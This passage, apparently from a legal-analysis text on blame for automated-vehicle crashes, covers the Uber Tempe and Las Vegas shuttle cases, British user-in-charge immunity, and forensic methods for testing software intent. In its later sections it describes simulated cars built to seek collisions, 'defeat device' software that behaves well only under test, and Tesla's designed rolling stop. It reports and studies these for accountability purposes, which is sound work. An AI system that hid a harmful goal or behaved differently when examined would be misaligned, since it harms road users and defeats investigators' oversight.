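The crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the fullest test of this approach because investigators could time what both the software and the safety driver did to a fraction of a second. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

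The sequence below follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Laser sensors class her as an unknown, static object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
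| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle, first static and then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; system registers an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds and system plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
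| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel |

The changing labels mattered more because the software discarded an object's past positions when predicting its path each time it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

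The one-second suppression was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so it had the system wait a second while it rechecked the hazard or the safety driver took over. The system didn't alert the driver when that second began. Uber had also capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, but the crash was only 1.2 seconds away when the suppression began. After the second passed, the system could no longer avoid the crash within those limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact.

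The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing body, repeated the scene with a moving dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

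Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same street. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it.

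The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have stopped in time. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. The NTSB therefore measured the driver's available time from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and the investigators concluded that a driver who braked within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight would have stopped in time.

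That estimate is cautious because it subtracts the whole braking time, although a car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. By the formula in the lorry example, she had about 2.8 seconds. She did not need to stop completely, because slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to get across.

A defence lawyer would still have had some arguments. The average takeover time in the research is 2.72 seconds, which leaves almost no margin. Police showed that a driver could see an officer with a bicycle from 637 feet away at night, but that driver was going at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But many of the people in takeover studies were free to do something else until the car alerted them, whereas Vasquez's employer paid her to be ready. On balance, the NTSB's word "likely" seems right. That would be enough for a civil court,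 but a criminal jury might have found it harder to convict.

The case never went to a jury. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her letter gave little reasoning, but it recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night, which is the question of notice. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

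Only one of those two offences depends on whether the death could have been prevented. To prove negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to show that her inattention caused the death, and so that an attentive driver would have prevented it. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so she could be guilty of it for watching a phone at 45 mph even if nobody could have saved Herzberg.

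Uber had far more time than Vasquez to prevent the death. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver. After the crash it removed the suppression, made the software store past positions and kept Volvo's braking on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors.

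### The Las Vegas shuttle

Four months before the Tempe crash, an attendant on a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas was watching but could do very little to prevent a collision. On 8 November 2017, the shuttle was carrying seven passengers on its first day of public service when a lorry ahead began backing into an alley. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle slowed as programmed, and the attendant pressed an emergency stop button just before it came to rest about three metres from the lorry. The lorry kept reversing while the attendant waved and banged on the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre hit it, but nobody was hurt.

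The attendant had notice and, by the standards of takeover research, plenty of time. He was trained, had driven coaches for about three years and regularly manoeuvred the shuttle by hand, but he had no controls within reach. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller needed to drive it or sound its horn was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also the policy of Keolis, the company running the shuttle.

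The NTSB identified the probable cause as the actions of the lorry driver, who had backed up expecting the shuttle to stop further away. It listed the attendant "not being in a position to take manual control" as a contributing cause. This criticism fits Keolis better than the attendant, because the company had told NHTSA in its application to import the shuttle that a trained person would be located where they could take control if needed. After the collision, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip.

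Both vehicles had a person on board who could step in. Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake but was not watching the road. The shuttle attendant was watching, but his only control was a stop button, which he had already pressed. A status test would treat them much alike if the law gave them the same title. A control test gives the attendant a defence, but Vasquez would need a different one.

### User-in-charge immunity in Britain

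Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes part of this approach a fixed rule by giving a user-in-charge immunity, which can continue briefly after a handover. If the car puts itself in a dangerous position and the person then takes over and breaks a traffic rule as a result, he is immune as long as his own driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver. Without this protection, he could be blamed for a collision even if the car had handed him control only a second earlier.

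The immunity covers the driving itself, including signals and lights. It does not cover the state or qualifications of the person, so someone who is drunk or unlicensed can still be guilty of the usual offences. There are also four exceptions:

- The car has issued a transition demand and the time for responding has run out. The immunity survives even this if the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.
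- The offence concerns where the car has stopped or parked, and the person has chosen to get out and leave it there.
- The offence is failing to pay a road toll or charge.
- Somebody has deliberately tampered with the car so that the feature runs where or when it should not, and the user-in-charge did this or knew of it.

The person who claims the immunity must prove that he was the user-in-charge and, normally, that the time for responding had not run out. This is hard for someone who may remember nothing of the crash. Losing the immunity does not make him guilty, however. The Act treats him as the driver for other purposes, but it does not treat him as having caused something the vehicle did if he did not in fact cause it.

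The immunity is wider than the control test in one respect. A user-in-charge might look up, see the car heading for a cyclist and have three seconds in which he could easily brake. If the car has issued no transition demand, he appears to commit no driving offence by sitting still. This is hard to accept morally, but the rule is as predictable as a status test. Responsibility for the way the vehicle drives moves to a company, which SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* calls the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE).

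In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity, and no court has ruled on what the exceptions mean.

### Where blame tends to fall

Critics of present practice argue that blame often falls on whoever was nearest, regardless of how much control they had. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, whom automation had left with an unusual and confusing situation at a critical moment.

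The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone in some respects. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although Uber had chosen to limit the car's braking, omit an alert and put only one operator in the car. But Vasquez was not merely a crumple zone, because she had a chance to prevent the death and was looking at a phone. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning that a person's visible mistake can end an inquiry too early. It is a poor reason to ignore the mistake.

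Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge this way. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control and a pedestrian died. If only one of them had made an error, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. If both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Jurors may judge differently, because they hear far more evidence than the participants did and lawyers on both sides try to correct their first impressions. But the bias appeared in crashes where the software and the driver both failed, which is the typical case.

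In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for designing systems that stay under human control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognize that they are morally responsible for its effects.

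Judged by these conditions, control in Tempe was poor even before Vasquez looked down. Everyone involved wanted the car not to hit pedestrians, but the software could not respond properly to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, so tracking failed. Whether tracing also failed is more debatable. Vasquez's training had covered the system's limits, but the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised automation complacency, the decline in people's vigilance when they monitor a machine that rarely fails. Perhaps nobody understood the whole system, including its human operator, well enough to meet the tracing condition.

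The two conditions are more demanding than the four-step test, and vaguer. A court can find out whether a brake pedal was within reach, but it would struggle to decide whether software "tracked" the right reasons. Even if the court found that the software did not, it would still have to decide which person to hold responsible. The conditions are more useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow a design on the road.

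### Inattention and earlier choices

An obvious objection to the control test is that it rewards inattention. When Vasquez looked up, she had about one second, which was too little time to avoid the collision. If the court considers only what she could have done at that point, she is acquitted because watching television left her no time to react. An attentive driver who saw Herzberg and braked a little late would be in a worse legal position. Wang, who was asleep in the passenger seat when his car stopped in the road, would have a complete defence.

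Supporters reply that the fault can lie in an earlier choice. A driver who knows he is ill, sets out anyway and then faints may be at fault for setting out. Vasquez could not prevent the crash in the last second, but she could have left her phone in her bag, where she told investigators it had been. She could also have looked up at any point in the preceding 39 minutes. Wang could have chosen not to drive after drinking.

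This reply works, but it needs a limit. If any earlier choice is enough, a court can always go back to the moment when the driver switched the system on, and the test becomes the same as voluntary delegation in the cruise-control cases. Even an attentive driver whose car swerves half a second before a collision would be liable. The earlier choice should therefore have to pass the same test as the later one, which requires that the person had reason to see the danger and a fair chance to choose differently. The mental element must also be present when the person makes that earlier choice. Someone who props up a phone to watch a show while supervising a test car may well be reckless, while someone who turns on a lawful system on a clear motorway ordinarily is not.

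It is harder to say whether a driver could have prevented her own complacency. The NTSB called Vasquez's glances at the console deliberate, but it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and both can be true. No one decides to become less vigilant after dozens of uneventful trips, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Still, a driver whose attention drifts for three seconds can argue much more credibly that the job wore her down than one who started a television programme before leaving the depot.

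The same reasoning applies to companies, which usually have less of an excuse. People at Uber made the decisions about the second crew member, the factory braking and the alert over months, with time to consult engineers and change their minds. They can hardly say they had no opportunity to prevent the harm, though whether any of them is guilty of a crime depends on what they knew and how unreasonable the risk was.

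## The view that the vehicle's own purpose can be tested

In some crashes, there is nobody in the vehicle to question, and nobody elsewhere had time to act. Suppose an empty robotaxi pulls into a junction and kills someone, and its data show that the software chose to go. A control test can lead investigators to the company's earlier decisions, but it doesn't examine the software's choice. Under the third approach, investigators try to establish the purpose of that choice. The software may have made a reasonable mistake about another car's movements, given the risk no weight or, in the worst case, treated the collision as a goal.

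Courts already decide what people intended without seeing into their minds. The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s, told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head to look at his intent, and had to judge it from what he did and said. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) build on this practice in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*. They take a "functional" view of intent, arguing that a legal finding of intent is a reconstruction after the event. On this view, a person harmed someone on purpose if the facts show conduct consistent with that purpose, and investigators can apply the same standard to a program's decisions.

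The view does not require the program to have a mind. Judson and colleagues are willing to assume that present systems are "fancy toasters" acting on behalf of a responsible person or company, which they call the controller. Words such as "aim" and "wait for" here describe a pattern in the vehicle's decisions, not feelings or wishes.

Even if the car is only a machine, its purpose may matter. Judson and colleagues cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". A company that released a car that behaves as if it were trying to hit people plausibly has more to answer for than one whose car made a defensible mistake. Judson and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much more, and under which law.

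A program is also easier to examine than a defendant in one respect. Investigators who have the code can run it in a close reconstruction of the same junction, with a different car approaching, and see what it does as often as they like, which no court can do with a human driver.

### Legal definitions rewritten for software

Investigators first need a definition of intent that does not depend on feelings. Hal Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, has rewritten the lawyers' categories with this in mind. Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions:

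- The program could have chosen a different action.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
- The result was its aim.

The result need not be likely. A gunman who fires at a distant target and happens to hit it still intended to.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because a program may contain nothing labelled as an aim. For such cases, Ashton suggests a counterfactual test of whether the program would have chosen a different action if the one it took could not have produced the result.

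A driverless delivery van might come up behind a cyclist in a narrow street and, instead of waiting, accelerate past and knock her down. The test repeats the situation with a barrier between them that lets the van pass but stops it from touching her. If the van now stays behind her, it was passing in order to hit her, which is direct intent. If it accelerates as before, it had some other aim, presumably to arrive on time.

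Now suppose her bicycle blocks the only way through and the van pushes it aside, injuring her. The van's aim is still to arrive on time, but pushing the bicycle is a necessary step towards it. Ashton calls this means-end intent and, like the criminal law, treats it as equivalent to direct intent. In a third version, the van can just squeeze through, but its mirror is almost certain to strike her. The blow is a side effect because it does not help the van arrive, and the van intended it obliquely if the van itself estimated that the blow was almost certain.

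Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a more mathematical account in 2018. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) sets it out step by step. The account assumes that the agent, here the van, gives every outcome a numerical value and picks the action with the highest expected value. To find out why the van picked an action, one imagines that an alternative action had also produced some of the same results. The intended results are the smallest set that would have made the alternative at least as attractive as the one the van picked.

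Suppose the van gains 100 points for arriving on time, loses 20 for striking the cyclist, and gains 1 for saving a little fuel by waiting. Squeezing past is certain to get the van there on time and to strike the cyclist, so it scores 80.

| Imagined alternative | Points | Better than squeezing past (80)? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and arrive late | 1 | No |
| Wait, but somehow arrive on time | 101 | Yes |
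| Wait, but somebody else strikes the cyclist | −19 | No |

The van would have waited if it could have done so and still arrived on time, so it squeezed past the cyclist in order to be on time. It would still have squeezed past if the cyclist were going to be hit either way, so hitting the cyclist was not its purpose. If the developers had awarded 100 points for hitting the cyclist and none for punctuality, hitting the cyclist would have been its purpose instead of arriving on time.

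The full definition also requires that the agent thinks the action could produce the intended result, and that no other result it could have produced would be worth more. Ashton finds the second requirement extreme, since people often settle for a result that is good enough. The calculation also needs values for situations that cannot occur, such as a van arriving on time without leaving the street, and it is not obvious where an investigator would find those values.

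On this account, the van does not intend to hit the cyclist, even if the collision is certain. Ashton illustrates the same result with a standard example from English law, in which a man blows up his own plane for the insurance money. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he intended to collect the money but not to kill the passengers.

Ashton closes the gap by adding a definition of oblique intent. A side effect counts as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen level, either given the action alone or given that the agent also achieves its aim. The second condition covers side effects of actions that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose the van has a 2% chance of getting through, always strikes the cyclist if it does, and otherwise leaves her unharmed. The probability of striking her is 2% given the attempt, but 100% given that the attempt succeeds. The definition doesn't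 set the level, but the "virtual certainty" that the House of Lords required in *Woollin* suggests that it should be very high.

Real driving software fits these definitions less well than the van does. Many learned systems choose an action directly from the situation without predicting its results, so there may be no "own estimate" to examine. The numerical values may have existed only during training. The methods researchers have tried on simulated cars therefore mostly examine the program's actions rather than its predictions or values.

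### Questioning a program with soid

Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid to query a program's decisions after a crash. In their example, an automated car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The automated car detects the other car's right-turn signal and moves into the junction, but the other car goes straight on and the two collide.

The automated car was at fault, but its move fits three explanations. A reasonable or "standard" car might have relied on the signal, as human drivers often do. An "impatient" car would have gone regardless of the risk. A "pathological" car might have been looking for a chance to crash while otherwise obeying traffic rules, as someone staging an insurance fraud would. The standard and pathological cars could even explain the move the same way, by saying that going straight on would bring them closer to their goal.

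An investigation with soid begins with the car's log. The investigator picks the critical moment, and the tool turns the logged values into equations. One equation might set the other car's position to 1.376 on the simulator's scale, and another might set its right signal to on. These values reflect what the car perceived, which may have been wrong.

The next step is symbolic execution, in which the tool runs the program on algebraic unknowns instead of particular numbers. Wherever the code can branch, the tool checks which branches are possible, follows each one and records the conditions that lead there. The result is a logical formula describing everything the program could do from that starting point. A second program, called a solver, then checks whether any set of values satisfies both the formula and the condition the investigator is asking about.

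The first, factual question is whether the software chose to move, given exactly what the log contains. It did in all three cars, which rules out an explanation such as failed brakes. For a counterfactual question, the investigator loosens one or more of the equations, for example by letting the other car's position be anything from 1.0 to 1.5, and excludes the actual situation.

The investigator can then ask two kinds of question about that range. With a "might" question, the investigator asks whether the car would have stayed where it was in at least one case, and if so, the solver returns an example. With a "would" question, the investigator asks whether the car would have done the same thing in every case, so a single counterexample makes the answer no. A yes to a "would" question is stronger evidence than a batch of simulated runs because it covers every value in the range, not only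 those somebody thought to try.

The tool leaves everything before the critical moment unchanged and freezes the surroundings while the program decides. Its answers therefore concern only what the car would have chosen to do. A court would need other evidence to establish whether a different choice would have prevented the collision.

Two questions are enough to tell the three cars apart.

| Car | What its training rewarded | Could a different signal have kept it still? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
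|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashing | Yes | No |
| Impatient | Speed alone | No | No |
| Pathological | Crashing, with a small reward for speed | No | Yes |

The standard car relied on the signal, and the impatient car would have gone whatever the signal was. The pathological car also ignored the signal, but at an empty junction it would have waited for the other car to pass in front of it. A timid car might also wait there, so waiting alone is not suspicious. But a timid car would presumably have stayed still if the signal had been different too, so for that car the answer to both questions would be yes. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for a car that waits when the way is clear and goes when it is not.

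The three cars drove in Gym-Duckietown, a simulated miniature town for testing driving software. They ran the same code but had different decision models. Judson and colleagues trained these models by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The tool had access only to the code and logs, not to the simulator or the rewards.

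Most queries took less than 20 seconds. The factual question took about 4 seconds, and questions about the signal took about 8. Adding a third car that was irrelevant to the decision roughly doubled the time without adding any paths through the program. Questions about a range of positions took much longer, roughly 140 to 280 seconds, because the number of paths rose from 3 to 19 and these tools are slow at calculations with decimal numbers.

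A few minutes of computing time hardly matter in an investigation that may last a year, but the growth in that time is more worrying. Adding one continuous range to the questions, at one junction in a toy town, made them some 20 to 30 times slower to answer, and a real vehicle's software handles far more measurements.

The timed experiments also tested a looser form of the second question, which was whether the automated car might ever stay still when the other car's signal and position could both vary. The impatient car never did, but the other two sometimes did. This was expected for the standard car, since a different signal was enough to stop it. The answers still separated all three cars because the signal question had already identified the standard car. But showing that a car might stay still for some combination of signal and position is weaker than showing that it would wait whenever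 it arrived first, and only the stronger finding would support an accusation of baiting.

One advantage of soid is that it examines the whole program, including the ordinary code around a learned model. In a second test, on software that classified people's health risks, the code around the model was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. An expert who examined only the model would have found nothing wrong, because the model itself was sound.

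### The intention-quotient and the scope of agency

Yes-or-no answers suit a program that always does the same thing in the same situation, but they work less well when the road is slippery and a pedestrian may or may not step out. For those conditions, a partly overlapping team proposed a numerical measure in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023).

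Their method needs a model of the world called a Markov decision process, which lists every situation that could arise, the actions open to the car in each, and the probability of each possible outcome. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation. A computer can use the model to calculate the probability *P* that the car's own policy leads to a collision, and the highest and lowest probabilities, *P*max and *P*min, that any permitted policy could achieve.

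The scope of agency, *P*max − *P*min, measures how much the car's choices could affect the outcome. The intention-quotient, (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min), measures where the car's policy falls between the least and most harmful ones. It ranges from 0 for a car that does everything possible to avoid hitting someone to 1 for a car that does everything possible to hit them.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept a score close to 1 as enough to speak of intent, because real systems lack the perfect knowledge and training that would justify requiring exactly 1.

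Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a dry road. The most aggressive policy would hit her with probability 0.9, the most careful with probability 0.1, and the car's own with probability 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A second later the car is on ice, and the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.94. The quotient has risen to 0.9, but the scope of agency is only 0.1, because the car can now do little to change the outcome.

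A quotient based on so little agency is also very sensitive to small errors in the probability. If the true probability on the ice were 0.91 instead of 0.94, the quotient would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The same error on the dry road would change it by less than 0.04.

The method scores a whole sequence by averaging the agency values, then averaging the quotients weighted by the agency at each moment. In this example, the average agency is 0.45 and the overall quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.77. The icy second barely affects the quotient because its weight is only 0.1.

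In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided that the agency was at least 0.5. They treated all other results as inconclusive. The example above is inconclusive despite its high quotient because its agency is just below 0.5.

When a result is inconclusive, the method uses counterfactual versions of the same events to gather more evidence. An expert can propose these versions, for instance by asking what the car would have done if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or a computer can generate them by varying the surroundings within set limits.

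### The pedestrian study

The team tested the measure on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and part of the road was slippery. The car could brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed was 5 metres per second. The model had about 120,000 states.

The team compared the car only with policies that do not stop it when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Without that restriction, the comparison would have included cars that avoid collisions by never moving. The team also counted a collision whenever the car and a pedestrian came within five metres of each other, measured along the road or across it. That threshold is convenient in a coarse model, but in a real case it would count many near misses as collisions.

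The crash gave a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of only 0.18. On that slippery road, with the truck in the way, even a car driving carefully might have hit the pedestrian, so the result was inconclusive. The team then varied how slippery the road was, where it was slippery, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of cars, and whether the truck was there. They added these variations, or traces, five at a time.

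| Traces examined, including the crash | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, both figures reached their thresholds, and the method classed the result as evidence of intent to hit the pedestrian. The analysis took a little over five minutes on an ordinary desktop processor.

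A defence expert could object that the procedure keeps adding scenarios until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit. The car's measured agency also depends on which scenarios are chosen, since a dry road and a clear view give any car more influence over the outcome. Agreeing on the number and range of scenarios beforehand would answer most of this objection. In this study the quotient was already above 0.75 after the first five variations, so the later ones mainly confirmed that the car had enough influence for the score to be meaningful.

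The team also compared three cars in the same crash. They were practically impossible to tell apart on the original events alone. After the variations, the first car had a quotient of 0.86, the second 0.53 and the third 0.14. The first and third needed 21 and 26 traces to reach a conclusion, while the second was still inconclusive at the limit of 100.

*Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, develops the method further and describes how the three cars worked. The scores matched the cars' designs, since the first was designed to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if the opportunity arose, the second to drive recklessly without regard to the pedestrian's position, and the third to drive cautiously.

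This is encouraging, but the team had written both the cars and the crash by hand. The experiment shows that the method can recover a purpose deliberately built into a small, fully known world, but not that it would find one that emerged unnoticed in training. Cano Córdoba calls the experiment a showcase and says that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same cars. Those judgements may also be an imperfect standard, since Awad found that people blame a machine less when a human has made a mistake too.

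The thesis adds a measure of commitment. A car is committed to a result if, from some point onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the result is still possible but not yet almost certain. An investigator could use this to distinguish a car that pursued a pedestrian for ten seconds from one that made a single bad choice. Legal ideas of intent often involve sticking to a plan, so commitment comes a little closer to them than the quotient alone.

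### Thresholds, models and access to the code

The thresholds are easy to attack in cross-examination. Cano Córdoba describes them as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests that the parties agree on them before the analysis, with stricter ones where the law requires stronger proof. Agreeing in advance would stop either side from choosing a threshold to suit the result.

A threshold is harder to match to a standard of proof. A quotient of 0.75 means that the car's probability of a collision lay three quarters of the way from the lowest achievable to the highest, not that there is a 75% chance that the car intended the collision. A judge who set the threshold at 0.5 because civil cases require more than an even chance would be confusing the two scales. In the pedestrian study, that judge would also have put the car that ignored the pedestrian in the same class as the car designed to hit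 him. The verdicts on the other two cars would be the same under any reasonable threshold.

The quotient also depends on a correct model of the world. If the modelled road is more slippery than the real one, braking appears less useful, the agency falls and the test may be inconclusive even for a dangerous car. Cano Córdoba and colleagues reply that simulators and "digital twins", detailed computer copies of physical systems, are becoming more accurate. Even if they are, a model of how a particular pedestrian was likely to behave will remain open to dispute. Soid does not need such a model because it analyses only the program's decisions.

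Both methods need the car's decision-making software, and soid also needs the real logs. Judson and colleagues assume that the code being examined is the code that was controlling the car. They suggest secure logging and other technical checks to support that assumption and to guard against a "defeat device", software that behaves well only when it is being tested.

A deeper difficulty is that in 2023 soid could handle only programs without random choices and did not support deep neural networks, on which many modern driving systems rely. Judson and colleagues hoped to add support for these networks by building on existing tools for verifying them. Cano Córdoba still lists translating a neural network into a policy as an unsolved problem. Using a large driving model that can generate descriptions of its decisions does not remove the problem, because a description may not match what produced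 the decision.

### Mistakes and haste

A policy does not reveal what the car took to be true. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that tries to drive at the speed limit but misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. It speeds only in low-speed areas, so from outside it appears to break the limit deliberately where people are most at risk.

Cano Córdoba replies that a car that systematically speeds because it misreads signs behaves like a car built to speed, and puts other road users in the same danger. This is a good answer for a regulator considering a recall, but a poor one for a criminal court, because a person who honestly misread the sign would not be speeding on purpose. Ashton's definitions likewise judge foresight by the agent's own estimate.

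In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never classed Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. If investigators used a world model with a pedestrian in plain view, the failure to brake could produce a high quotient, although nothing in the record suggests that the software was trying to hit her. A tool such as soid is less prone to this error because it starts from what the car registered. With Uber's logs, its queries would be about a "vehicle", an "unknown object" and a "bicycle".

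The quotient can also fail to distinguish haste from an intent to hit someone. If a pedestrian is directly ahead, a car whose only goal is speed and a car whose goal is to hit her may both accelerate. Suppose that accelerating gives the highest possible probability of a collision, 0.9, and braking the lowest, 0.1. If both cars accelerate, each has a quotient of 1, and more precise measurements of that moment would not distinguish them.

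Cano Córdoba answers that the two cars behave differently at other moments. When the pedestrian is still waiting at the kerb, the car whose purpose is to hit her has a reason to hang back until she is vulnerable, while the hurrying car drives past. Suppose hanging back gives the highest probability of a collision at that point, 0.6, and driving past gives the lowest, 0.1. The hurrying car's quotient there is 0, and its weighted average over the two moments is 0.8/1.3, about 0.62. The other car still scores 1. On this view, recklessness and negligence tend to produce scores in the middle of the range, and the reckless car in the study scored 0.53.

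This test works only if the investigator includes situations in which an impatient car and a murderous one would act differently. If the pedestrian were always directly ahead, every impatient car would look murderous. soid's queries about the pathological car were revealing because one of them concerned an empty junction, where a car in a hurry had no reason to wait.

A car that does aim at a result can also get a middling score. Cano Córdoba explains that such a car may fall short of the best policy because its training ended early, it was balancing several goals, or its training environment differed from the real road. A car built to hit pedestrians but bad at it might therefore also score 0.53. English and Texas law treat an incompetent attacker very differently from a reckless driver, but the quotient alone is not enough to tell them apart.

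Even a reliable finding of purpose would not establish who should be held responsible for it. Judson and colleagues leave open what a court should do when the software shows a harmful purpose but the controller's documents suggest otherwise. Their pathological car sought crashes because they had rewarded it for crashing. A company might produce the same behaviour by accident, through a badly designed reward that nobody there understood. An investigator could then get the same answer for both cars on every question.

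## The view that the intent to look for is the company's

Tests on a car cannot show whether anyone at the company wanted it to act as it did. Supporters of the fourth approach therefore treat a vehicle's purpose only as evidence of what people chose, and use its behaviour to help find the engineers and managers responsible.

Courts have also looked at the intent of the people who set up simpler machines, rather than the machine's. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it shot a trespasser in the leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the couple, including $10,000 to punish them, though neither was in the house at the time.

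Unlike a shotgun on a wire, which does one thing, a driving program does thousands, most of which nobody decided individually. An inquiry into a company's intent can therefore end in several different findings. Suppose a driverless car rolls past a stop sign and hits a cyclist.

| Finding | What investigators discover | Mental element it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm was the aim | Somebody designed the car to hit people | Direct intent |
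| Unlawful driving was a chosen feature | Somebody designed the car to roll past stop signs | Intent to break the traffic rule, but not to injure |
| The company accepted a known risk | Tests showed that the car sometimes missed cyclists, and managers released it anyway | Recklessness, if the risk was unjustified |
| Nobody knew | The behaviour emerged in training and no test revealed it | Negligence at most, if the company should have found it |

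Carmakers are unlikely to want their cars to hit people, so a finding that someone aimed to cause harm would mostly concern a saboteur. Choosing to break a traffic rule and accepting a risk of injury are easier to confuse, because a company may do both at once. But engineers may sincerely believe that rolling past a stop sign is safe on an empty road, in which case they intend the traffic offence without consciously taking an unjustified risk.

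### Tesla's rolling stop

The clearest example of unlawful driving by design is Tesla's "rolling stop". It arrived on 20 October 2020 in a software update for the limited group of customers testing the "Full Self-Driving" beta, and it let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every road without stopping. Tesla set out seven conditions for it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves:

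- The function was on in the car's settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

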